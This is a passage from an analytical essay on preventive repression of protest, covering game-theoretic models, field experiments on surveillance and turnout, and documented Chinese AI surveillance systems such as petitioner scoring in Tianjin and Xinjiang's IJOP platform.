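μ < B* × (the chance that the regime fails to block a secret plan).

If the opposition values a protest at 10 and a secret plan has a 30 per cent chance of producing one, the opposition will make such a plan only if it rates the effort of secrecy below 3. Better surveillance would tend to lower that chance, so fewer plans would be worth the effort.

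Any protest that still takes place is one that the regime thought unlikely. If blocking a protest harms the regime a fifth as much as the protest itself would, the regime blocks any protest it thinks more than 20 per cent likely, and only those it thinks less likely go ahead. In March 2011 the Zimbabwean authorities mobilised riot police and arrested organisers after signs that the opposition was planning a march, and no march took place. The political scientist John Makumbe was sure that protest would come eventually, and said that "when it happens, the state structure will be caught napping."

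This makes a forecasting system's record hard to interpret. EMBERS did well partly because Latin American organisers announce their marches. In a state that blocks announced protests, the same system might miss most of the protests that occur, even if its forecasts helped the government prevent many others. Some of the surprise that Kuran took as evidence of hidden discontent may have a similar explanation, because a government that stops every protest it foresees can only fall to one it didn't foresee.

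The government would also find it hard to check its forecasts. If it closes a square and nobody comes, it cannot tell whether it prevented a protest or reacted to a false alarm. To find out, it would have to ignore some warnings, which few rulers are likely to risk.

The basic model assumes that blocking always works and leaves out any anger it causes, though a fuller version allows blocking to fail. The model also treats spontaneous protests, such as those after Mohamed Bouazizi's self-immolation, as protests that take very little effort to coordinate. This is a reasonable shortcut for a model of planning, but the model therefore explains little about what triggers them.

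### Evidence from security alerts

To measure prevention in practice, Andirin and colleagues used security alerts that Crisis24, a risk-management firm, issued to business clients from 2010 to 2019. The alerts covered 150 countries. In the average country, they gave advance notice of 47 per cent of protest days and reported violence or arrests on 27 per cent.

The researchers turned these alerts into a monthly index of prevention. A country scores 0 in any month when a protest took place that the alerts had anticipated on or before the day it happened, and 1 in every other month. They reasoned that if a private firm knew about a protest in advance, the state probably also knew and chose not to stop it.

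The index is an upper limit on how preventive a state is. A contented country where nobody protested would also score 1, and so would a tolerant one whose opposition always planned in secret. Gaps in the alerts also raise the index. The alerts included only 24 per cent of the large-city protests that an expert database recorded in Iran, although they covered severe natural disasters much better.

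Andirin and colleagues also added internet searches, news coverage and social media posts, but these barely changed the index. The alerts already contained most of the information that helped to predict protests.

The index follows known episodes of repression fairly well. In Bahrain in 2011 it rose during martial law, from March to June, although protests continued throughout the year. In Thailand it still indicated prevention in some months after the military government lifted martial law in April 2015, while restrictions on protest remained in force. Across seven episodes in six countries, the index rose by an average of 0.37 in the six months after repression tightened. It rose by only 0.15 after formal declarations of martial law or emergency, and that rise could be due to chance. The stronger result depends partly on the researchers' judgement of when repression tightened.

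Prevention increased when governments had more money. Andirin and colleagues compared the index with world prices for each country's commodity exports, which most governments cannot influence. When these prices rose by about 10 per cent, the index rose by 4.5 percentage points, or roughly one extra month every two years in which an anticipated protest did not happen. The researchers found no similar effect on suppression, and no clear link between prevention and the size of the economy.

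In terms of the cutoff rule, a richer government has more to lose and can more easily afford to act. But it can also afford to buy off unions and other groups that usually announce their protests. That would also raise the index, so the finding doesn't prove that the extra money paid for repression.

Foreign governments respond mainly to violence they can see. In the month after a country suppressed a protest, the chance that the United Nations, the European Union or a rich country would announce sanctions over human rights or democracy rose by about half a percentage point, from a baseline of 0.65 per cent. Preventing a protest had no such effect, though the difference between the two estimates is not statistically clear. The United States, for example, imposed sanctions after Cuban security forces violently suppressed protesters in July 2021, but not when the authorities confined dissidents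 to their homes that November to stop another protest.

The model implies that sanctions for suppressing protests create a bad incentive. They increase L*, the regime's loss if a protest goes ahead, which lowers the cutoff for acting on a warning, so the regime prevents more protests. A ruler with good forecasts would be better able to switch from suppression to prevention.

Outsiders who count only visible abuses could therefore think a state is becoming less repressive when it is becoming more so. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) shows in a related model that observed repression may fall as total repression rises. Regimes hide some of it, and fear keeps some activists from challenging the regime. Titova and colleagues used the model to estimate monthly repression in Russia from 2020 to 2025.

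### Conceding instead of preventing

A government can also use a forecast to find out what people want and give them some of it. Muthiah and colleagues, who built EMBERS, argue that this could benefit both sides. Protests show what matters most to people because protesting takes much more effort than answering a poll. If a government responds to a grievance in time, organisers may cancel the march or draw fewer people to it. This would spare everyone the disruption and the risk of violence.

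They extend the argument to dictatorships. Scholars often say that a dictatorship collapsed instead of negotiating because its rulers had no credible information about what citizens really felt. With better information, a ruler might see that the regime cannot last and agree to an orderly transition, as authoritarian governments did in Chile, Uruguay and several other Latin American countries. Muthiah and colleagues accept that governments, democratic or not, could abuse prediction systems. Their remedy is transparent and accountable democratic government, which offers little protection to people living under a dictatorship.

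Whether a ruler concedes depends on the expected losses from the alternatives. Suppose a protest has a 10 per cent chance of happening and the ruler would lose 1,000 units if it did, so doing nothing means an average loss of 100. Closing the square means a loss of 20 and leaves a 2 per cent chance of protest, for an average total of 40. A concession means a loss of 30 and leaves a 0.5 per cent chance, for a total of 35, so the ruler concedes. If new technology then cuts the loss from closing the square from 20 to 10, the total for that option falls to 30, and the ruler closes the square instead of conceding, even though the forecast hasn't changed.

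Concessions also have to come early, while the demands are still limited. Brazil's protests in June 2013 began over a fare rise, but protesters were soon also complaining about corruption, government spending and police brutality. President Rousseff eventually proposed a plebiscite on political reform, which the government later abandoned. A forecast made before the first surge in protests might have led the authorities to reconsider the fare rise, but the EMBERS forecasting system did not predict that surge.

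If the government concedes whenever a forecast predicts serious enough unrest, it could also encourage people to threaten protests over things they care little about. It would then lose the information that Muthiah and colleagues value, because threatening to march is much easier than marching.

History gives a more serious reason to doubt that better information would ease transitions. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined 270 episodes of democratisation since 1800, using eight definitions of the term. He judged that mistakes by rulers who were trying to keep power probably contributed to 67 to 85 per cent of them, depending on the definition, with an average of 74 per cent. The rulers deliberately chose democracy, without first making such a mistake, in only about 23 per cent. These are some of the mistakes he counted, and an episode can include more than one:

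| Mistake | Share of democratisations |
|---|---|
| Making concessions that strengthened the opposition | 8–12 per cent |
| Refusing concessions that would probably have weakened it | 9–15 per cent |
| Using too little repression, surveillance or censorship | 10–15 per cent |
| Using too much repression, or aiming it badly | 16–29 per cent |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 19–27 per cent |

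Accurate forecasts could have helped rulers avoid some of these errors. General Pinochet held a referendum in Chile because he was certain he would win, and better information about public opinion might have led him to postpone it. Concessions can also prolong a regime. King Louis-Philippe of France refused to give the vote to another "fifty or a hundred thousand" people shortly before the revolution of 1848 overthrew him. Treisman thinks an early compromise would have improved the king's chances of staying in power.

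Treisman's evidence also partly supports the EMBERS team. In 12 to 24 per cent of cases, democracy probably came from a compromise between groups that had fought to a stalemate, as with Uruguay's agreement of 1984. If a forecast convinced both sides that neither could win, they might reach such a deal sooner.

The 74 per cent figure overstates how many transitions better forecasts could have prevented. It includes errors that have little to do with predicting protest, such as alienating the army or losing a war. Treisman studied only countries that democratised, so his study does not show how often rulers make the same mistakes and survive. The figure depends on his judgement of what rulers could have done differently. A research assistant who independently coded fourteen of the episodes also found mistakes in twelve, though.

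Some rulers ignored warnings. Tocqueville warned of rising popular anger before the French revolution of 1848 and proposed reforms he thought would keep the country stable. In Mali, ministers warned President Moussa Traoré of unrest before his fall. He accused them of "panicking for nothing" and refused to make even promises he could later take back.

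## How citizens and officials respond to early repression

When a government acts on a warning of unrest, some of the people it watches give up, while others get angry or organise more secretly. Local officials may change what they report. Technology helps both sides, because organisers use phones to invite people to a march and the police use the same phones to track them.

### Prevention against organisation

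*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) uses game theory to work out which side gains more. In its model, an authoritarian government chooses how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression, such as monitoring activists. An opposition group chooses how much effort, p, to put into organising strikes and protests. They choose at the same time because neither can see clearly what the other is doing.

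Let S(r) be the probability that the government stops the opposition from organising at all, and G(p) the probability that the opposition topples the government if prevention fails. The government then falls with probability

[1 − S(r)] × G(p).

The government gets 1 if it stays in power, and the opposition gets 1 if it topples the government. Effort reduces each side's payoff, but better technology, t, makes the reduction from extra effort smaller for both.

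A government that expects more organising does more to prevent it, but an opposition that expects more prevention organises less, because its work is more likely to be wasted. Better technology makes both repression and organising easier, which gives the government two reasons to repress more. The opposition can organise more easily but also expects more repression. As technology improves, abuses and successful prevention therefore always rise together, while the opposition's effort may rise or fall.

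In Dragu and Lupu's worked example, S(r) = r, G(p) = p, and the costs of effort are r²/2t and p²/2t. The government's best choice is then r = tp and the opposition's is p = t(1 − r). Solving the two equations gives r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²), with these results:

| Technology, t | Chance that prevention succeeds | Chance that the opposition wins if prevention fails | Chance that the government falls |
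|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 3% |

Technology at first makes the government more likely to fall. Past a turning point at about 0.58, it makes the government safer.

Dragu and Lupu also tried a version of their model in which technology helps only the opposition. Prevention still increases, and past a certain point the government again becomes less likely to fall. But it has to devote so much to prevention that it would rather block the technology. Governments that can choose which technologies to allow should therefore last longer than those that can't.

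These results depend on strong assumptions. In the game, the opposition is a single player that calculates its chances, which leaves out crowds of strangers who surprise even the organisers. More repression also always makes prevention more likely to succeed, and it never makes anyone angrier. Suppose instead that, with t at 3, successful prevention had a 5 per cent chance of provoking an uprising that toppled the government. If neither side changed its behaviour, the government's chance of falling would rise from 3 to 7.5 per cent.

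### What people learn from a closed square

Dragu and Lupu do not settle why governments hide some repression, such as digital surveillance, but display soldiers on dates such as the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Governments probably display soldiers partly to look strong.

Looking strong can work even when everyone knows that the government exaggerates. Edmond (2011), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, gives each government a strength, θ, that only it knows. It falls if the share of citizens who act against it is greater than θ. The government can pay to exaggerate its strength by an amount a. News outlets care partly about the truth and partly about pleasing the government, so the strength they report is

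θ + (1 − m)a,

where m is the weight they give to the truth. Each citizen gets a slightly different impression from these reports.

Citizens can't simply subtract the government's exaggeration, because governments of different strengths exaggerate by different amounts and citizens have no way to pool everything they have heard. More news can then help the government, because when citizens have many reports, their impressions cluster tightly around the inflated average, and a small exaggeration can deter nearly all of them at once. More reliable news has the opposite effect. In the model, a given percentage rise in reliability matters twice as much as the same rise in quantity.

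A line of riot police may exaggerate a government's strength in much the same way. But if people think the government closes a square because of a forecast, they can infer part of the forecast from the closure. Suppose they put the chance of a large protest on Friday at 5 per cent, and believe the government would close the square 80 per cent of the time if a large protest was coming and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. When they find the square closed, they should raise their estimate to about 46 per cent.

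When a government closes a square because it predicts a protest, it reveals much of its forecast, even if it keeps the forecast itself secret. People at the barriers can also see that others have noticed the closure, which helps make the news common knowledge. The more accurate people think the forecasting system is, the more they learn from the closure. A government can make closures less informative by also closing the square on quiet days, or on the same date every year, but this adds to the cost of prevention.

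Karpa (2026) notes in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* that visible repression can also look like weakness. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a related risk, which they call the "panopticon bluff". Governments and technology firms exaggerate what AI can do, and people censor themselves because they might be watched. The bluff works until people see the system fail. In Iran, many women kept defying the headscarf rules in front of cameras the state had installed to catch them.

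### When more checks backfire

*Preemptive Repression* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2019) examines when early repression deters organisers and when it backfires. In its model, a small group of dissidents can set off a protest only if all of them take part. The security forces check people at random and stop anyone they catch preparing. Each dissident can pay for countermeasures that make the checks useless. If the dissidents have a lot to gain from protest, more checks make them less inclined to buy countermeasures, and protest becomes less likely. If they have little to gain, more checks make protest more likely.

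Heavier early repression can make a protest more likely, as a made-up case with three dissidents shows. The protest needs all three and is worth 4 units to each, while protection from arrest costs each of them 1 unit. If the police catch an unprotected dissident 20 per cent of the time, protection is worth at most 0.8 units, so nobody buys it and the protest goes ahead about half the time. If the police raise the rate to 30 per cent, protection is worth 1.2 units to anyone who expects the other two to have it. All three may then buy it, which makes the protest certain.

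Suppose the protest is worth 10 units to each dissident. With checks at 20 per cent, protection is worth buying whatever the others do, so the protest is certain from the start. With checks at 70 per cent, a dissident who expects the other two to go unprotected also expects the police to catch at least one of them, so protection is worth only 0.63 units. If all three think this way, nobody buys it and the chance of protest falls to about 3 per cent.

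In both cases, more checks could also have the opposite result, depending on what the dissidents expect of one another. A government would therefore need to know how much the dissidents want the protest and how much they trust each other, and it can learn little about either by counting angry posts.

De Jaegher and Hoyer found that governments can keep early repression from backfiring by checking very little. To benefit from deterrence, they have to keep checks high, which only a far-sighted government does. A short-sighted one would presumably be tempted to save money by cutting checks once the dissidents had given up.

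De Jaegher (2025), in *Whom to Repress*, considered which dissidents a government should target. When a protest depends heavily on everyone taking part, the government does best to concentrate on the least motivated dissidents. A government that reads private messages to choose these targets might therefore find it more useful to learn who is wavering than who is in charge.

### A field experiment in Hong Kong

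All of this depends on how people respond when they expect others to protest. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with students at a Hong Kong university around the city's annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016. A week before the march, the researchers asked the students whether they planned to go and what share of the other students surveyed they thought planned to. About 17 per cent planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to a randomly chosen two-thirds of the students. Two weeks after the march, they asked everyone whether they had gone. A total of 1,234 students completed all three surveys.

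The figure changed what students expected. Those who had guessed too low raised their estimate of how many fellow participants would actually march by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with similar students who did not get the figure. Those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by about 9.5 points. Their own attendance moved in the opposite direction:

| Student's first guess | Marched without learning the figure | Marched after learning the figure |
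|---|---|---|
| Below 17 per cent | 3.5% (10 of 288) | 1.4% (8 of 585) |
| Above 17 per cent | 0.9% (1 of 113) | 7.3% (18 of 248) |

Students became less likely to join the march after learning that more people planned to go than they had thought, and more likely after learning that fewer did.

Only 37 of the students marched, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the result for students who had guessed too low is only weakly significant. But the two groups were separate tests, and both showed an effect in the same direction. The usual biases would have shifted the results in the opposite direction, since people who hear that something is popular tend to say they did it too.

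Cantoni and colleagues suggest three explanations. Some students may have felt free to stay at home if enough others were going. The students also thought the government was more likely to crack down on a larger march. And joining a small march is a stronger sign of commitment, which may matter to people with very political friends.

In Granovetter's threshold model, a bigger crowd can only bring more people out. The Hong Kong students behaved as though some people also have an upper limit, a crowd size above which they stay at home. Suppose half a city is protesting and 60 per cent of its people have thresholds of 50 per cent or less. In Granovetter's model, the protest will grow to 60 per cent of the city. But if a quarter of that 60 per cent decide they aren't needed, it will shrink to 45 per cent. A government might therefore reduce turnout among such people by announcing that it expects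 a huge crowd.

This probably does not apply to every uprising. The Hong Kong march took place every year, and the authorities largely tolerated it. Where all protest is illegal, as in much of Eastern Europe before 1989, people expect a crackdown whatever the size of the crowd, and a bigger crowd mainly makes each person safer. Cantoni and colleagues therefore expect one-off uprisings, which either topple a regime or end in defeat, to fit the threshold model better.

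### How surveillance changes willingness to protest

A survey experiment in mainland China supports this distinction. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, asked more than 500 students at two universities to read about a campus issue. In different versions, the authorities used digital surveillance, human agents, or no surveillance. Both kinds of surveillance made students less willing to protest and to express political views.

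Students who read about surveillance also expected fewer others to take part, and Xu's analysis suggests that this was an important reason they were reluctant themselves. This result fits the threshold model and is the opposite of the Hong Kong result. But Xu measured intentions, not attendance, and did not directly change students' expectations of others, as Cantoni and colleagues did.

Human surveillance clearly reduced students' trust in other people and their belief that the regime was legitimate, while digital surveillance reduced trust only slightly and had no clear effect on that belief. Xu argues that people react strongly to the presence of a human spy but not to cameras or software.

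Evidence from outside the experiment suggests the same. In August 2015, explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people, and online surveillance and censorship in China increased tenfold. People who answered a national survey just afterwards had less confidence in free speech and in petitioning the government than those who answered just before, but trusted other people just as much.

If Xu is right, governments can expand digital surveillance with less of the anger that makes false alarms so damaging. This advantage may not last once police act on the data, because an arrest is intrusive however the police chose their target. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, propose that people's reactions also depend on whether they realise the state means to control them. Krakowski (2022) argues that surveillance can even lead people to protest, and Xu cites research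 by Hager and Krakowski as evidence that human surveillance has sometimes provoked protests.

Support for surveillance in freer countries also depends on its purpose. In experiments in Russia, Germany, Turkey, the United States and Estonia, Karpa and Rochlitz (2024), in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, found that people were less supportive of digital government systems when they knew how governments might misuse them. About 41 per cent of Americans still approved of a system that could identify people at unauthorised protests, according to Karpa, in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*. Approval was 33 per cent among people under 30 and 51 per cent among those over 60. These figures measure approval of surveillance, so they don't show who would stay away from a march because of it.

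### What secrecy costs protesters

People who still want to protest can make themselves harder to watch. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe people using coded language, moving to private chats and leaving their phones at home. Hong Kong protesters used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and some Russian activists wore make-up designed to confuse facial recognition. In China in 2022, protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words.

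In *When Visibility Becomes a Liability*, Çetinkaya and Lubrani (2026) describe "self-shielded contestation", in which protesters cover their faces, avoid recognisable symbols and communicate through encrypted messages and temporary accounts. The protesters also rotate their organisers, do without central leaders, and split large actions into smaller ones at different times and places.

These methods do not protect everyone equally. In Turkey, during the protests that followed the imprisonment of the mayor Ekrem İmamoğlu, punishment often came long after a demonstration. Students and younger activists kept protesting, while journalists, academics and public employees increasingly stayed away or censored themselves. Çetinkaya and Lubrani found similar patterns in Serbia and Georgia. Their comparison of the three countries cannot show how many people stayed home because of surveillance, or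 how many would have stayed home anyway.

Secrecy also makes it harder to reach new people, because strangers cannot see messages in a private group. A private group becomes less secure as it grows. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of passing its plans to the police, a group of ten has about a 10 per cent chance of containing an informer. The chance rises to 63 per cent for a group of 100 and 95 per cent for a group of 300. Organisers can limit the damage by dividing people into small cells, but then each cell knows less about what the others are doing.

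If every marcher wears a mask, onlookers can't tell whether they are seeing the usual activists or ordinary people. In Lohmann's account, onlookers learn most from seeing ordinary people march. Splitting a march into twenty small ones makes it harder to police, but nobody sees the whole crowd, so the protest does less to create common knowledge.

Siegel's simulations suggest that a movement without fixed leaders is hard to stop with arrests. But it may also have nobody who can negotiate with the government or hold the movement to an agreement. Çetinkaya and Lubrani think self-shielded protest could become an effective alternative to mass protest if it found new ways to provide continuity and representation. Otherwise, they expect governments to absorb small, scattered protests without changing policy. In Georgia, protesters got a response from the government over its "foreign agents" law,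 but more surveillance followed.

### How repression spoils the data

The same caution makes a government's data less informative, so the more repression there is, the less an AI system can learn from what people write. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

Yang tested this with an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reports that AI became less accurate at censorship when more censorship and repression had come before. The drop was larger in crises, when a government most needs accurate information. More of the same data barely helped, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). Adding posts on similar subjects by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors do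 not control, made the system significantly more accurate.

Current language models are trained on text from around the world, which already provides much of this remedy. They can recognise criticism that a censored website would never contain, but they can't recover what a frightened person in a particular city decided not to write. A forecast depends on how many such people there are.

In Karpa's experiment in Kazakhstan, a reminder of government surveillance led people to skip more sensitive questions, mainly those who followed foreign media. In November 2023, 5,025 people took an online survey, and some first read that the government could access information about their online activity. They answered about 3.3 percentage points fewer of the sensitive questions than people who had not read the reminder. The drop was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 points among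 the rest. Assuring people that encryption protected their answers made no detectable difference. The reminder's effect was small, but Kazakhs already live with heavy surveillance, so many may have been censoring themselves before they read it.

Repression can reduce open criticism even as discontent grows. Suppose 300 people in a town of 1,000 are discontented and a tenth of them criticise the government online, so the police see 30 critics. After a wave of arrests, 400 people are discontented but only 2 per cent of them still post criticism, so the police see 8. A system still using the old rate of one critic for every ten discontented people would estimate that 80 people were discontented, a fifth of the true number.

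Officials also add errors. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local officials may suppress alerts and leave out incidents if national leaders demand stability, or exaggerate threats to look loyal and hard-working if leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have a reason to overstate how reliable they are. A model trained on officials' reports could end up predicting where officials exaggerate instead of where unrest is likely.

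Digital surveillance does remove one source of error, because it doesn't rely on informers, who, as Xu points out, often lied to settle personal disputes or earn rewards. But someone still has to decide what to report to the central government. A ministry could avoid this by collecting the raw data itself, though it would then have to interpret local events without local knowledge.

### Data that are harder to fake

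People also produce data without expressing any opinion, by carrying phones, taking trains and paying by card. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes how China's transport, payment and "smart city" systems feed data into surveillance. In the United States, Karpa reports, government contractors buy location data collected through advertisements in phone apps. Users of the resulting tools can draw a circle around a protest and see where the phones go afterwards.

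This is a good answer to part of the data problem, because it is easy to praise the president online but seriously inconvenient to live without a phone or a bank card. Avoiding surveillance can also attract attention, though usually not much. In a city of a million phone users, perhaps 1 per cent have their phones off on any given evening. If 500 protesters also switch theirs off, they account for only about 5 per cent of the phones that are off. The police would learn far more if twenty people who often meet switched their phones off at the same time.

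Location data help identify people who went to a protest and spot a group that has begun to gather. They are much less useful for estimating people's thresholds for joining, because before the first surge most of the people who will join later are at home or at work like everyone else.

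## What governments are known to have used

Governments can buy software that tracks phones, scans posts and scores people, but a brochure or a sale doesn't show that the software has ever stopped a protest. The weakest evidence about a system shows only that someone has proposed, marketed or demonstrated it. Stronger evidence shows that a government has bought it, and stronger still that officials have used it. The strongest evidence would show that using it stopped a particular protest.

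The label "predictive policing" also covers several tasks. Forecasting an event means estimating when and where a protest will happen, as EMBERS did. Flagging a person means marking someone for attention because of what they have done, where they have been or whom they know, even if nobody expects a protest. Identifying a face means putting a name to someone on camera, often after a protest has ended, and a police force can do this well without being able to forecast protests.

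### Patents, brochures and a demonstration

Thompson reports in *Can Bahrain predict a protest?* that Geolitica, an American company formerly called PredPol, used its commercial crime-forecasting software to show where past protests in Bahrain had taken place. This seems to have been only a demonstration, and it is unclear who the possible customers were or whether anyone bought the system. A map of past protests doesn't test whether the software can predict new ones. EMBERS's baseline model scored well by assuming that recent kinds of protest would recur, and a system that learns from past locations is likely to share that strength but miss protests unlike earlier ones. Thompson also reports that Russia was developing an AI tool to detect and prevent protests using news reports, social media and video surveillance.

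Chinese institutions have proposed many such systems. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a December 2025 patent by the Fujian Police Academy for software to spot "potential mass incidents", an official term that covers protests, strikes and riots. It would use cameras, sound sensors and official reports to alert police as soon as a crowd began to build up abnormally. If it missed an incident, it would review the recordings to improve. Because it detects crowds that are already forming, it would give police minutes or perhaps hours of warning. That could still help them in a case like Maoming, where hundreds of people gathered before tens of thousands joined.

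Other patents are about people, including one from a university in Chongqing that deals with petitioners, who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities. Sensors and cameras in the offices where citizens meet officials would warn police of heightened emotion. The software would also treat petitioners as high-risk if they had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had gone without steady work for over a year, were homeless, or had not left home for at least seven days. A petitioner could meet any of the last three conditions without expressing a political view.

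Some of the proposals rely on general-purpose language models. In August 2025, Guizhou Normal University suggested using OpenAI's GPT models to predict "social governance incidents" from reports on people's personalities, long-term emotional states and exposure to "negative cultural influences". The patent does not explain how anyone would collect data on these influences. A company in Shenzhen proposed using Meta's Llama to search social media for negative sentiment, mainly to monitor natural disasters and city infrastructure. China Media Project considers Chinese models the more likely choice, partly because foreign ones could leak data.

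It is unclear whether police will fully deploy these systems. Many of the patents followed a 2024 speech in which China's premier said that AI could quickly modernise "social governance", which includes managing unrest. The patents may therefore reflect what institutions think officials want more than what works.

Camera companies have marketed simpler tools. According to Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled*, the Chinese company Dahua advertised such cameras, then deleted the references after IPVM, a surveillance research firm, asked about them. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China* reports that IPVM also found technical documents from Hikvision, another Chinese camera maker, that listed alarms for "unlawful assembly, procession, demonstration" alongside gambling and fire hazards. Both tools detect a protest only after it has begun.

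### City brains and opinion monitoring

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, contains no documented case of a model forecasting a demonstration in its chapters on policing, censorship and ethnic minorities. Many readers may have got the impression in December 2025 that China was already forecasting protests, because a CNN article by Yeung, *China's censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems*, included "predicting public demonstrations" among the uses of AI described in the report.

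The closest example in those chapters is a 2023 tender from Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, for software that would "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms" and find illegally parked vehicles. The tender did not specify which crowds would merit an alarm. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, won the contract. The alarms can go to Pudong's "City Brain", an operations centre that tracks 150 indicators, such as emergency calls and the number of people in parks. By 2021 the centre had access to at least 290,000 cameras. The tender is good evidence that the town bought software to detect crowds, but not that it bought software to predict unrest.

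Ryan and colleagues also suggest that language models could help the authorities act quickly on large amounts of data, whether to clear up after a traffic accident or to prevent "a nascent protest". They give no example of a protest being prevented this way. They warn that both police and vendors have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of the capabilities they describe may be marketing.

Many local police forces announced in 2025 that they had added DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to their systems, and often mentioned risk prediction. Police in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, gave more detail than most. Their system analyses suspects' movements and the characteristics of vehicles to help decide where to send officers. The police say the system is in use, but tracking suspects and their vehicles is very different from forecasting protests.

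The evidence for automated censorship is much stronger. AI systems on Chinese platforms scan posts, flag possible violations and delete banned material within seconds. Staff watch dashboards for spikes in sensitive words and for possible "public opinion incidents". Platforms can also restrict accounts or delete groups of posts before people mobilise. Human reviewers still handle satire, coded language and sudden changes in what is politically sensitive. Ryan and colleagues examined about 100 job advertisements for this work, and the most common salary was between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month (about 420 to 840 US dollars).

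Censorship of this kind can prevent a protest that no one has forecast. If a platform deletes every call to meet in a square on Saturday, few people will know when to come. But the software has to recognise those calls, and Chinese-language systems do badly with Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Companies have little commercial reason to fix this, because the languages have so few speakers.

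The state is therefore funding the work directly. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops language models for all four languages. One of its goals is a platform that combines opinion monitoring, early warning and decision-making. Ryan and colleagues report that the government is already testing some systems for analysing opinion in minority languages. If these work well, people who write in those languages will lose some of the protection they have had because software couldn't understand them.

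### Software that scores petitioners

Police in Tianjin, China, made the best-documented purchase of software meant to predict protest. *An Invisible Cage*, a 2022 New York Times investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes a system they bought from Hikvision in 2022 that scores petitioners on how likely they are to travel to Beijing. Local officials want to prevent these trips because a complaint in the capital can expose their wrongdoing, and the central government does not want groups of angry citizens gathering there.

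The score depends on a petitioner's family and social relationships, past trips and personal circumstances. Officers can also label the person's temperament as, for example, "paranoid", "meticulous" or "short tempered". According to the procurement document, users should raise the risk level of anyone who has low social status or has been through a major tragedy. The document mentions training machine-learning models on the data only as a future step, so the first scores probably came from hand-written rules. If so, the system would have applied the police's existing beliefs about petitioners to more people without testing whether those beliefs were right.

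A score like this doesn't forecast when a protest will happen. But a petitioner has to travel to Beijing, and police can infer the timing when the person buys a train ticket or leaves the district. A spontaneous march is harder for police to anticipate because people may only have to walk a few streets.

Many other police forces have bought systems built around lists of people. In more than 100 procurement documents that the Times reviewed, the software targeted "key persons", including petitioners, political agitators, drug users and people with mental illness. Police can often set their own alarms. One company's product let them request a warning whenever four people with a history of protest entered the same park. Police in the city of Nanning bought a system in 2020 that could raise an alarm when four or more key persons checked into the same hotel or neighbouring ones. Such alarms could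 detect a meeting of known activists but would miss first-time protesters, who are not on the list and who may have mattered more in the Arab Spring, according to Steinert-Threlkeld's study.

The New York Times' *A Surveillance Net Blankets China's Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* (2019) found similar lists and location alarms in Zhengzhou, though it was unclear how well the police were using them. The 2022 investigation likewise called the new technologies "largely unproven".

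Petitioners' accounts show that police stop journeys. The Yang family, from rural China, tried to go to Beijing 20 times in a few years, but masked men seized them, often before they set out. Voice for Tibet's *US tech companies enabled the surveillance and detention of hundreds of thousands*, which reposts an Associated Press investigation, reports that the government receives the family's train bookings, purchases, messages and phone calls. More than a dozen cameras surround their house. Another petitioner, 74-year-old Zhang Yuqiao, turned off his phone, paid in cash and bought train tickets to false destinations. He told the Times that officers came to his house whenever his phone was off.

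These accounts are good evidence of preventive repression with digital tools, but weaker evidence of prediction. The Yangs had tried many times before, and Zhang Yuqiao had been petitioning for most of his adult life, so police could have expected another attempt without a model.

The economist Noam Yuchtman told the Times that a system which often sends officers to people's doors can discourage unrest even if its predictions are inaccurate. Superiors judge officers partly on how they respond to automated alarms, according to experts and public police reports. An officer may therefore take a bigger personal risk by ignoring a false alarm than by making an unnecessary visit.

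### Mass detention in Xinjiang

The Chinese government has used predictive policing most extensively against Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in the western region of Xinjiang. Its main system there is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), built by a state-owned military contractor. In 2016 the contractor announced that the platform would collate information on people's everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism.

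Police and other officials use a phone app to exchange information with the platform. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a security company in Berlin reverse-engineered a copy of the app from November 2017. The investigators had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so they could see what the app prompted officials to record and investigate, but not live data from the central system.

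Officials recorded details as specific as people's height to the centimetre and the colour of their cars. The platform also tracked phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitored people's use of electricity and petrol stations. It flagged people who used more electricity than it classed as normal, used a phone registered to someone else, or left their home area without permission. The app treated 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious, along with habits such as avoiding the front door. It directed officers to investigate the relatives of people who had obtained a new phone number.

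A flag could restrict someone's movements, since the platform worked with checkpoints across the region. It could also lead to detention in a "political education" camp. Credible estimates put up to one million people in the camps, in a region with about 13 million Turkic Muslims.

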